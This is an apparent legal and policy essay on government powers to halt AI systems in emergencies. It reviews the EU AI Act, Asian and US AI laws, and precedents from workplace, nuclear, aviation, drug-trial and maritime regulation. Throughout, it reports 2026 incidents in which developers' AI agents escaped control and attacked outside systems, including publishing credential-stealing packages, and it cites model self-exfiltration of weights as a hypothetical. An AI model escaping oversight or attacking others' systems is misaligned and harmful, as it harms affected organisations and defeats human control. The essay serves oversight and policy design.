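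Under Article 93, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can require mitigation, but the text does not require one before a recall, which is the more drastic step. In an emergency the Commission could therefore try to go straight to withdrawal, perhaps within days. A developer could reasonably argue that there must be a breach first, because the Act's explanatory recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, presents all of these measures as ways to enforce compliance with the obligations. No court has had to choose between these readings. A drafter could avoid the uncertainty by giving the emergency power its own trigger.

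### The first four months of enforcement

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before telling the public, according to an official quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official spoke on 31 July, two days before enforcement began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday, which may be when the news came out. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. The Commission said on 1 September that more than thirty companies had received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE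 réclame des informations*. The Commission did not name any of them until 9 October, when Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed to dpa-AFX (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026) that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

Virkkunen said in Lisbon in November that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on Friday, 6 November, this time asking how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She added that it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

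The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. This was eighteen weeks after OpenAI told the public about Hugging Face. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not announced an evaluation, a measure under Article 93 or a fine.

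The known attacks of the summer had ended before the Commission's powers began, so it was investigating past events, not responding to an emergency. It wouldn't necessarily need four months to stop a model. But the record shows how much the Commission depends on developers for basic facts, and it would have to base any direction it gave in an incident on those facts.

### Which incidents developers must report

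The Act's definition of "serious incident" is one reason the Commission may hear about an incident late or not at all. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

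*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" dates from when the Act covered only AI systems with a specific purpose. Legislators added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared but did not adapt the definition. LawAI considers harm to property the only part of the definition that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, and "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects. OpenAI reported the attack, but on that reading it had no duty to.

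In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain OpenAI's handling of both incidents, which is plausible but unproven.

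The contrary reading relies on the purpose of the reporting duty. The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. That could mean only attacks on a model, but one of the examples is a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests that the model can be the attacker. The code of practice more clearly requires its signatories to report when a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to a serious cybersecurity breach. LawAI favours this reading, and it is the better one, because a regulator responsible for loss of control needs reports of models breaking into other companies' systems. But neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. The Commission's more detailed draft guidance on serious incidents does not settle the matter, because it covers only high-risk AI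 systems, as the law firm Freshfields points out.

LawAI recommends that the Commission confirm the duty covers attacks by models and extend it to near misses that show a material increase in risk. It also suggests protecting developers from sanctions if they report, as aviation regulators do for people who report safety problems.

### Models that are still being tested

A more basic dispute is whether the Act covers unreleased models. According to European Commission guidance, the rules apply to companies that place models on the EU market, and the Act exempts some research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think these limits prevent the Commission from regulating testing. But a Commission official told Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing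 but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

LawAI also gives a narrower argument for the same conclusion. An internal OpenAI model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July, two days before the break-in. If Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, the report had to cover every model that played a significant role, including the internal one. This argument would not apply to an incident involving only unreleased models.

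Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest measures may not fit the problem. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability to others, so, like export controls, they don't stop a developer from running the model itself. If the Commission had ordered OpenAI to withdraw Sol from the EU in July, the agents would have kept running. An order to mitigate the risk might require OpenAI to end a test run, but the Commission would first have to evaluate the model.

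The EU AI Act requires a stop button only for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in recruitment or medical care. Perez notes that the button is for the people overseeing the system and that the Act gives no public authority the power to press it. The EU has delayed most of the rules for these systems until December 2027 or later.

### South Korea and Vietnam

South Korea's government has been able to require an emergency shutdown since 2020. Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, as Perez describes it, lets the head of any central government agency require developers, providers and users to activate one "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Those who receive an order must comply unless they have good cause not to. Officials can act before the harm occurs and without first finding that anyone broke the law.

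An agency could require a company to activate a shutdown function that the company doesn't have, because the science minister can only recommend that companies build one in. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because every central agency holds it and none has a dedicated organisation for using it. The power would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which did not threaten anyone's life or body.

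Under South Korea's Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, the science minister can order a company to cease or correct a violation if an investigation finds that it has breached its safety duties. Perez distinguishes this from an order to halt a running system. Suppose a company's agent is attacking a hospital's network and the company also lacks the monitoring that the law requires. The company could end the violation by installing the monitoring while the attack continued. If the company had met all its duties and the agent escaped anyway, there would be no violation to end. The two kinds of order can overlap, since the only way to end some violations may be to stop providing the system. But a government that needs to halt a system immediately should not have to prove a breach first.

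Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, lets regulators intervene before a company has failed to act. According to Perez, Article 12 requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system and notifying the authorities. Government agencies can also require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment "when necessary". For systems already running when the law took effect, another article lets the authorities request suspension or termination if they find a risk of serious harm, even without an incident. Perez calls the law's allocation of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he examined. But the law is only a few months old, and a Vietnamese order would be difficult to enforce against a developer whose staff and computers are all in California.

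### China

Chinese authorities have planned for AI emergencies more openly than most governments, but few of their documents give anyone the power to stop a model. The table separates law from guidance, drawing on Zhang and colleagues for the emergency documents and on Perez for the rules on AI services.

| Document | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Law | Regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a problem or the circumstances are serious |
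| Measures on human-like interactive AI services (2026) | Law | Providers must limit or stop a service on discovering a major security threat; regulators can suspend it, or order it stopped if the provider refuses to make corrections |
| Emergency Response Law | Law | Divides the response to any emergency into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery |
| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | Government plan | Lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases as risks to monitor and prevent |
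| Emergency response guidelines for generative AI services (2025) | Guidance | Sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and proposes a response for each phase |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (updated 2025) | Guidance | Makes preventing loss of control a governing principle |

The binding measures on AI services are part of a system for controlling information. They let officials withdraw a chatbot from public use, but they might not cover a model that escaped from a laboratory before launch, because it might not be part of any service. The guidelines deal more directly with loss of control, but they are a standards committee's advice to companies on how to prepare. Zhang and colleagues propose making some of this preparation compulsory. Frontier developers would have to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures at set levels of capability.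 They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes, and largely leave emergency response to others.

### American state laws

No American AI law lets an official halt a running model, even during or after an incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to report certain incidents. Those reports may contain little information, and LawAI points out that California's emergency office cannot require a technical investigation or even a follow-up report.

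### The argument of *The Law of Stop*

Perez concludes from these laws that legislators have treated stopping an AI system as a matter of installing an off switch, although it is harder to decide who may use the switch and on what evidence. He also wants the law to specify whose knowledge counts when deciding whether to stop a system.

To test this, Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 entries from a public database of AI incidents, and settled their disagreements under rules he wrote beforehand. He kept 1,213 incidents, and in 972 of them, about 80%, nobody stopped the system while the harm was going on. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical mechanism in the system itself. Companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers made the rest. Perez judged that a stop was possible in 632 of the cases without one, but that legal or institutional authority was missing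 in 506 of these and technology in the other 126.

This result tells us little about frontier models, though it looks like strong support for new powers. Many of the cases concern deepfakes and other harmful content, which Perez chose to count as legal gaps. Among cases involving agents acting with little supervision, 30 lacked the technology and only five lacked the authority, the reverse of the overall result. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots, and just six involved software agents. The two language models' judgments of whether a stop had been feasible also matched in only about 60% of incidents. Perez acknowledges these limits. The summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence about frontier developers, though they are few.

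His reading of the laws doesn't depend on these figures and is more persuasive. An agent can run on one company's server while calling a model on another's and using tools that belong to a third. Cutting off the model prevents new output but doesn't cancel instructions already sent, and shutting down the agent's server may not stop the agent if its program is restarted elsewhere. None of the laws he examined provides for a halt at several of these points at once. This mattered less in July because OpenAI ran both the agents and the models on its own computers. It would matter much more if the agents belonged to thousands of customers.

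Perez proposes that developers and others who control these points be required to maintain the ability to stop a system there. Governments would get an emergency power to order interruptions at the infrastructure level, and supervisors and independent evaluators would get an enforceable right to the evidence they need. He also criticises existing laws because none fully specifies what evidence a company must preserve after a stop or when it may restart the system. A developer that receives a government direction would need to know both on the first day.

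## Precedents for stopping a dangerous activity at once

Few AI laws let an official halt a running system before it has hurt anyone, but regulators of older industries have had similar powers for decades. Workplace inspectors, nuclear and aviation regulators, and the officials who supervise drug trials can all stop an activity they judge dangerous without first going to court or proving that it has caused harm. Drafters can borrow some tested wording from these precedents, which also include a case where an official stopped something that turned out to be safe and one where an agency used its power too late.

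### Workplace safety

*Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 22* (1974) allows a British inspector to stop an activity, such as a workshop's use of an unguarded saw, if she believes it involves, or will involve, a risk of serious personal injury. She doesn't have to find that anyone has broken the law, but if she thinks someone has, she must name the provision and give her reasons. She stops the activity by serving a "prohibition notice", which identifies the source of the risk and directs the person in control to stop until they have dealt with it. The notice can take effect immediately and can cover work that has not yet begun.

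The recipient has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal under section 24. The notice stays in force during the appeal unless the tribunal agrees to suspend it. Anyone who ignores the notice in the meantime commits an offence, even if the tribunal later cancels it.

The leading case on these appeals is the UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). In April 2013 four inspectors visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea and decided that corrosion had weakened the stairways and gratings to its helideck so much that someone could fall through. One of them served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed in May, removed the metalwork in July and had it tested. According to an expert report of March 2014, every piece passed the British Standard strength test except one panel, which an inspector had hit with a fire axe during the visit to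 see how corroded it was.

The tribunal said it would have upheld the notice, with changes, if it had considered only what the inspector knew or should have known. After considering the test results, it found there had been no risk of serious injury and cancelled the notice. In appeals that reached the Supreme Court, the inspector argued that the tribunal should have ignored the later evidence. The Court of Appeal in England had accepted the same argument in another case in 2015. The court reasoned that an inspector acts in a possible emergency and can be right to act on a danger that later turns out not to have existed.

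The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in February 2018. Lady Black explained that the inspector's opinion is enough to issue a notice, but the appeal is against the notice itself, so the tribunal has to decide whether the risk existed when he served it. The tribunal can use any relevant evidence, including evidence found afterwards. She did not think this would make inspectors timid. Cancelling a notice implies no criticism of the inspector, who often has to decide urgently on incomplete information. He might even feel less inhibited knowing that a tribunal can correct a mistake.

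This division of labour seems right for AI incidents, where an official would have to act on even less information. But correction can be slow. Chevron's test results took almost a year, and the final judgment came nearly five years after the notice. The UK Supreme Court also pointed out that under the Act an inspector cannot withdraw a notice that has already taken effect, even if new evidence completely convinces him that he was wrong. A drafter should not copy this flaw. The appeal succeeded only because the metal still existed and could be tested. A tribunal reviewing a direction to an AI developer would need the model's weights and activity logs from the day of the direction, so the developer would have to preserve them.

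Section 22 is not limited to particular machines or industries. A British inspector could in principle use it against an AI developer if the developer's model was interfering with hospital equipment, for example, though this would be a novel use of the power. Section 22 would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which put nobody at risk of physical injury.

### Nuclear power

In the UK, the power to shut down a nuclear plant comes from a condition of the operator's licence. The *Licence condition handbook* (2017), published by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), reproduces the standard conditions. Under Condition 31, if ONR so directs, the operator must shut down any plant, operation or process on the site within the period ONR specifies, and cannot restart it without ONR's consent. The condition does not specify the circumstances in which ONR may give this direction. ONR attaches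 conditions under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 in the interests of safety, so it would have to use the power for that purpose, but it does not have to show that an accident is likely or that the operator has broken a rule. The condition does not provide for an appeal. An operator could ask a court for judicial review, but the direction would stand unless the court suspended it.

Condition 22 is a closer model for AI testing. It lets ONR halt an experiment on an existing plant, and the operator again needs consent to resume. ONR's inspectors can also serve prohibition notices, because section 18 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes ONR responsible for enforcing the Act on nuclear sites.

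The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a similar power but must follow a much more detailed procedure, set out in eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*. The NRC can issue an order because of a violation, "potentially hazardous conditions" or other facts that it considers sufficient. The recipient can normally demand a hearing before the order takes effect, but the NRC can make the order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) traces immediately effective orders back to 1962.

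A recipient can challenge the order's immediate effect straight away by producing evidence that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff must then persuade a presiding officer that they have "adequate evidence". A 2005 ruling defined this as reliable, probative and substantial evidence, which need not show that the staff are more likely than not to be right. The officer generally decides within 15 days and cannot suspend the order in the meantime. Even if the officer rules against the staff, the order stays in force until the commissioners consider that ruling.

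Since 1991 the NRC has also been able to issue orders to unlicensed people who are otherwise within its jurisdiction. Congress or Parliament might want a similar power for AI, so that the government could also direct external testing firms such as Irregular.

The NRC issued an immediately effective order for the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1987. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), its regional office heard on 24 March that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. An investigator interviewed staff throughout the following weekend, and according to an internal NRC memo, those interviews established an immediate safety concern. On 31 March the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down Unit 3. Unit 2 was already shut down for refuelling.

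The investigation had found that operators and supervisors had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, and that managers knew or should have known. Once, a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators were asleep at the same time, according to testimony reported in the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. There had been no accident, but the NRC reasoned in its order, quoted in Lochbaum's *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (2018), that it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, which made the plant's continued operation an immediate threat to the public.

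The company had to produce a detailed plan before it could ask to restart. Two years later, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order, as the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported. Unit 2 stayed shut until May 1989 and Unit 3 until December. Lochbaum attributes the long shutdown to the many other problems the same poor management had caused.

The NRC took only one week to go from a tip to an order. But in 1987 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the commission had no guidelines on which safety or management problems would justify a shutdown, and that the commissioners could not agree on any. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) judged the handling of the restart reasonable but recommended criteria for restart decisions too.

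Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, thinks the NRC was also inconsistent. In 2007 the agency learned that security guards at the same plant were sleeping on duty, again with managers' knowledge, and it imposed neither a shutdown nor a fine. I find this comparison less damning than he does, because a reactor needs alert operators all the time, while guards matter mainly if someone attacks. Still, without published criteria, the company could not have known in advance what would lead to a shutdown.

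### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an emergency order under section 46105(c) of Title 49 of the US Code if its Administrator believes there is an emergency related to safety in air commerce that requires immediate action. It can do so without notice or a prior hearing. A company that objects has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court, and the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The FAA also has a separate power to suspend a company's or pilot's certificate immediately. The certificate holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is really an emergency, and the Board has five days to answer.

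On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA understood much of the danger within days. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive warning that a false reading from a single sensor could trigger repeated nose-down commands and possibly make the plane hit the ground. The directive told airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual, and Boeing began work on a software fix. On 3 December the FAA's analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A House committee made this analysis public a year later.

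The FAA let the planes keep flying. Its estimate covered several decades and a future fleet of thousands of aircraft, whereas only a few hundred were in service, and the agency expected the new instructions to control the risk until the software was ready. On those assumptions, a crash in the next few months looked unlikely. But they depended on how quickly pilots would recognise the fault. The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killed 157 people on 10 March 2019, just over three months after the analysis.

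China and Indonesia grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after its second fatal crash, and Britain and the EU followed on 12 March. That day the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found no systemic performance problems and no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the plane on the morning of 13 March, after studying satellite data on the flight path. The FAA did the same a few hours later, citing evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite data that showed similarities between the two crashes. It lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months.

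All these regulators faced roughly the same uncertainty but drew opposite conclusions from it. The British regulator cited its lack of flight-recorder data as a reason to stop flights, while the FAA treated the lack of data linking the crashes as a reason to let them continue. The FAA's critics explained its decision differently, saying that it had certified the plane, had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees, and was slow to admit a mistake. The House committee's final report in September 2020 strongly criticised the FAA's relationship with Boeing. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

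The statute allowed the FAA to act in November or December, since it required only an official's opinion that there was an emergency. But a low threshold for using a power doesn't compel an official to use it. The law might do more by requiring the official to record, within a day or two of learning about a serious incident, whether she will use the power and why. Under that requirement, the FAA would have had to defend its December estimate before the second crash.

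### Drug trials

A company must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days before testing a new drug on people in the United States. If the FDA does not object, the trial can begin, but the FDA can still stop it at any time with a "clinical hold" under section 505(i)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The main ground for a hold is a finding that the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants' safety, given the trial's design, the researchers' qualifications and the participants' health.

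The FDA's regulations add other grounds, including that the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk. A similar ground would be valuable in an AI statute, because a regulator could stop a test when the developer cannot explain what its model is doing, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

The director of the FDA division responsible for the drug can impose a hold by telephone and send the written explanation up to 30 days later. Normally the FDA tries to settle the problem with the company first, but it can skip this step if participants face immediate and serious risk. A company that disagrees can ask the FDA to lift the hold, and the FDA has to answer in writing within 30 days. The company can also take the dispute to more senior officials, but the hold stays in force during either process.

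In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger took part in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with drugs and a strict diet. Researchers infused him with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene, and he died four days later, on 17 September. The trial stopped, and on 21 January 2000, after inspecting its records, the FDA put a hold on all human trials at the university's gene-therapy institute.

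According to the FDA, the researchers had failed to pause the trial and consult the agency when earlier participants suffered serious liver reactions, as the trial's own rules required. The FDA had lost confidence in how the institute ran its research, much as the NRC had at Peach Bottom, and did not have to show that any of the other trials was about to hurt someone. In May the university announced that the institute would stop running human trials. In 2005 the university agreed to pay about $517,000 to settle the government's claims, without admitting them.

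Of the four regimes, this one is the most like a power over an unreleased model. The product is still being tested and few people depend on it, so a halt delays the developer but does not take a service away from the public. A hold prevents new doses but cannot recover those already in patients' bodies, just as a shutdown cannot recall what an agent has already sent to other people's computers. The regime's weakness was that the FDA relied on researchers for information. The warning signs were in their records, and the FDA did not see them in time to save Gelsinger.

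### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Ortega (2025) argues in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that the incident regimes for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research are good templates for AI, because the worst accidents in all of these fields could kill thousands of people within months. That similarity may justify rules of comparable strength for AI, but whether the same rules would work depends on what regulators can see and control.

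The four regimes differ more in this respect than the phrase "licensed industries" suggests. The last row of the table describes a hypothetical frontier AI regulator in the UK or the US to which Parliament or Congress has given only a power of direction.

| Regime | Inspectors on site | Permission needed in advance | Agreed measure of danger | Physical thing to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety (UK) | Visits, with a right of entry | None for most work | Inspector's opinion, informed by technical standards | Usually a machine or a place |
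| Nuclear power (UK and US) | Regular presence; resident inspectors at US reactor sites | Licence | Detailed operating limits, but no clear US threshold for a shutdown in 1987 | A reactor |
| Aviation (US) | Inspectors oversee airlines and manufacturers, which do many of the checks themselves | Certificates for aircraft, airlines and pilots | Numerical estimates of risk | Aircraft |
| Drug trials (US) | Occasional inspections | 30 days' notice to the FDA | Judgment of unreasonable risk, plus the trial's own stopping rules | Supplies of the drug and further doses |
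| Frontier AI | None by right | None | None in law; companies use their own scales | Computers, while the developer controls every copy of the model |

The lack of a licence is a limited problem for an AI regulator. British workplace inspectors do not rely on licences in most industries, and the FDA mainly needs to know that a trial exists, who is running it and what they plan to do. Advance notice of large training runs and risky tests would give an AI regulator much the same information. A licence would also give the regulator leverage, because the operator could lose it, and could impose continuing duties. ONR's licence conditions, for instance, require operators to rehearse their emergency plans and keep records of operations. Operators must also ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that radioactive material cannot escape without being detected. OpenAI had no comparable legal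 duty to detect its agents' escape in July 2026, but a statute could impose such duties without a licensing system.

Agreed measures of danger would help, although the older regimes have relied on them less than one might expect. The NRC closed Peach Bottom without a settled threshold, and the FAA kept the planes flying despite an estimate of 15 crashes. Prohibition notices depend on an inspector's opinion. That opinion draws on long experience of what corroded steel or an unguarded blade can do, yet the inspectors at Chevron's installation were still wrong. Nobody has comparable experience of AI agents that escape their developer's control. An official relying only on her opinion might stop harmless work or miss a serious warning, and developers would have little idea what to expect.

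Ortega offers a partial substitute. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment. If a developer had claimed that its test agents could not reach the internet, the first escape would have counted as an incident because it disproved that claim, whether or not the agent attacked anyone.

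This is similar to a drug trial's stopping rules, and it avoids the need for one measure of danger that fits every model. One weakness is that a developer could write vague claims that no event would clearly weaken, so someone outside the company would need to review them. Another is that Ortega limits his proposal to systems that developers have released to the public, which would exclude the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. He acknowledges that the same method could in principle cover internal use, and after the summer of 2026 a legislature seems to have little reason to leave that out.

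Whether there is a physical thing to stop matters most once copies of a model have spread, because a government cannot ground an open-weight model as it can a fleet of aircraft. In the 2026 incidents the developers still held the models, so there were machines to stop, but the right ones were hard to find. Peach Bottom's managers knew which reactor the order meant, whereas OpenAI took about ten days to find and shut down every version of the models involved. A direction to an AI developer would therefore have to allow time for a search, and the developer would need an accurate list of what it was running and where.

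The most serious gap is the lack of inspectors with a right to enter, ask questions and see records. AISI has none of these rights. At Peach Bottom, a week was enough because the investigator could question the control room staff. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, different teams at OpenAI had seen separate warning signs. An investigator with the power to interview all of them, and a reason to do so, might have connected the signs in time.

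Inspectors would not catch everything. The NRC had resident inspectors at its reactor sites in 1987, but it still learned about the sleeping operators from a tip after at least five months. AI inspectors would also need rarer skills than those needed to spot a sleeping operator, because few people can make sense of 70,000 messages between software agents. The METR and Redwood Research team did much of that work in six days, though it had OpenAI's cooperation and knew which week to examine.

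The comparison therefore holds for the legal form of the power. All four regimes let an official act on a reasoned judgment before anyone has proved harm, and none of them automatically suspends an urgent order when the recipient challenges it. Two of the four do this without a full licensing system. The comparison fails if a legislature copies the power to stop without the rights of entry, duties to report and expert staff that officials need to know when to use it. A minister with only an AI version of section 22 could have stopped OpenAI's tests in July 2026, but would not have known in time that there was a reason to.

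## Precedents for taking charge after an accident has begun

A prohibition notice works because stopping work makes the workshop safe. A tanker drifting towards rocks with a dead engine needs a tug and a harbour, and its owner may be unable or unwilling to find them. Closing a bank during a run may leave thousands of firms unable to pay wages. Legislators have therefore let officials direct everyone who can help in such cases, or take control themselves. An AI incident could require the same powers if a model had spread beyond its developer's computers, or if hospitals relied on the service that an order would cut off.

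### Ships in distress

In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon, carrying about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, ran onto a reef near the Isles of Scilly. The wreck lay in international waters, and British ministers had no clear legal power over it. After ten days of failed salvage, they sent aircraft to bomb it and burn the oil. In 1971 Parliament gave ministers the power to direct a ship's owner, master or salvors after an accident that threatened large-scale oil pollution, and to take over if a direction would not be enough. In 1997, four years after the tanker Braer was lost off Shetland, Parliament lowered the threshold from pollution "on a large scale" to "significant" pollution.

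Ministers had held this power for 25 years when the tanker Sea Empress grounded at the entrance to Milford Haven in February 1996 and spilt some 72,000 tonnes of oil over the next five days. HM Coastguard blames the agencies involved, saying they set no priorities, had no leader and made no decisions. Lord Donaldson, a retired senior judge, reviewed the response and made 26 recommendations in March 1999. The government accepted all of them, according to The Independent's *Lord Donaldson of Lymington*. The most important was to give one official ultimate control of salvage. This official is the Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention (SOSREP). Robin Middleton became the first SOSREP that October.

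Middleton soon found a gap in his powers. In TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 1* (2003), Brian Iddon, the MP who sponsored the bill that closed the gap, described a tanker with a faulty engine that arrived at Milford Haven in a gale. The SOSREP could order the ship into sheltered water, but he could not make the owner of a private oil jetty let it unload. The Marine Safety Act 2003 added a power over jetties and other coastal land, and let the SOSREP act on risks to safety as well as pollution. Donaldson had recommended the power over jetties four years earlier, according to the explanatory notes in Department for Transport's *Marine Safety Act 2003* (2003).

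### What the SOSREP can order

The current powers are in Schedule 3A of the *Merchant Shipping Act 1995*. The SOSREP can give a direction if, in his opinion, an accident has happened to a ship, it has created a risk to safety or a risk of significant pollution, and the direction is necessary to remove or reduce that risk. An "accident" includes an event that creates an imminent threat of material damage to the ship or its cargo, so he can act before any damage occurs. He doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. A narrower power, which doesn't require an accident, lets him order a ship to move, stay where it is or leave UK waters, although it generally doesn't cover a foreign ship that is only passing through.

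After an accident, he can direct, among others, the ship's owner, master and pilot, the owner of a hazardous cargo, the salvors, the harbour authority and anyone who controls a suitable jetty. An AI statute that allowed directions only to the developer would repeat the mistake Parliament corrected in 2003.

If a direction has failed, or would probably not achieve enough, the SOSREP can act directly. He can send people to take control of the ship, or have it sunk. A comparable power over a data centre would be of little use without engineers who understood the developer's systems.

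Anyone who disobeys a direction commits an offence and can be fined. They have a defence if they tried as hard as possible to comply, or reasonably believed that complying would seriously endanger human life. The first defence would matter to an AI developer that overlooked one version of a model, as OpenAI did in July 2026. A court should be able to treat that oversight differently from a refusal to search.

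The SOSREP must also withdraw a direction as soon as reasonably practicable once it is no longer necessary, and must consider any request from its recipient to change or cancel it. A workplace inspector, by contrast, can't withdraw a prohibition notice already in force.

### Why one official decides

Bringing a leaking ship into a bay may pollute the bay but spare a much longer stretch of coast. David Jamieson, then a transport minister, told MPs in 2003 that this was why a minister should not make the choice. He argued that the SOSREP, being "separated from direct political control", could take an unpopular decision in the wider interest.

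The other reason is speed. According to *The United Kingdom National Contingency Plan for Responding to Marine Pollution Incidents* (Maritime and Coastguard Agency, 2024), the SOSREP can make urgent decisions "without delay and without recourse to higher authority". The SOSREP is expected to consult environmental bodies and local authorities as far as practicable, but doesn't have to accept their advice.

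This independence has a weaker legal basis than the plan suggests. Schedule 3A gives the powers to the Secretary of State. The SOSREP is an employee of the Maritime and Coastguard Agency and can use those powers only "in so far as they are delegated", as the law firm Ashfords (2025) puts it. A minister who disliked a decision could presumably withdraw the delegation. A drafter who wants an independent decision-maker for AI incidents should name the post in the Act.

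The SOSREP usually gives no formal directions. If a ship's owner is slow to hire a salvor, the SOSREP can warn that he will use his powers unless the owner does so promptly. Otherwise the salvors follow their own plan with his agreement or tacit approval. Donaldson insisted that an official who watches a salvage plan and does nothing has in effect approved it and shares responsibility for it. On that view, the US aviation regulator made a decision each day it left the 737 MAX flying after the first crash, and an official who knew about a runaway model and did nothing would also be deciding to let it continue.

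The contingency plan requires everyone involved to rehearse in a full simulation every 18 months. The simulations alternate between a shipping accident and an offshore oil and gas accident, with tabletop exercises in between. Ports must keep their own pollution plans up to date.

### The beaching of the MSC Napoli

On 18 January 2007, the hull of the MSC Napoli, a UK-registered container ship, cracked in a storm in the English Channel. Helicopters rescued all 26 crew. The abandoned ship carried nearly 4,000 tonnes of fuel oil and 2,318 containers, 159 of which held dangerous chemicals, according to *Environmental monitoring conducted in Lyme Bay following the grounding of MSC Napoli* (Law, 2008).

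French and British officials agreed that the *Napoli* must not sink in deep water, where oil might leak for years and nobody could recover it. According to *The UK Response to the Napoli Incident*, the French could find no suitable refuge within about 200 miles. Plymouth was too shallow, Falmouth could not handle containers, and the voyage there would have put severe strain on the hull. The officials chose Portland, in Dorset, and tugs had the ship in tow by that evening.

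In the early hours of 20 January the cracks widened and the stern began to sink. After consulting environmental bodies and local authorities, Middleton decided to run the ship aground in Lyme Bay, off the Devon village of Branscombe. He already knew from earlier planning which sites might be suitable. At least one activist had told officials to keep the ship out of Lyme Bay, according to TT Club's *MSC Napoli*. Cedre's *Response organisation* says that the SOSREP "gave directions for salvage actions", which could mean formal directions under Schedule 3A or informal instructions that the salvors accepted.

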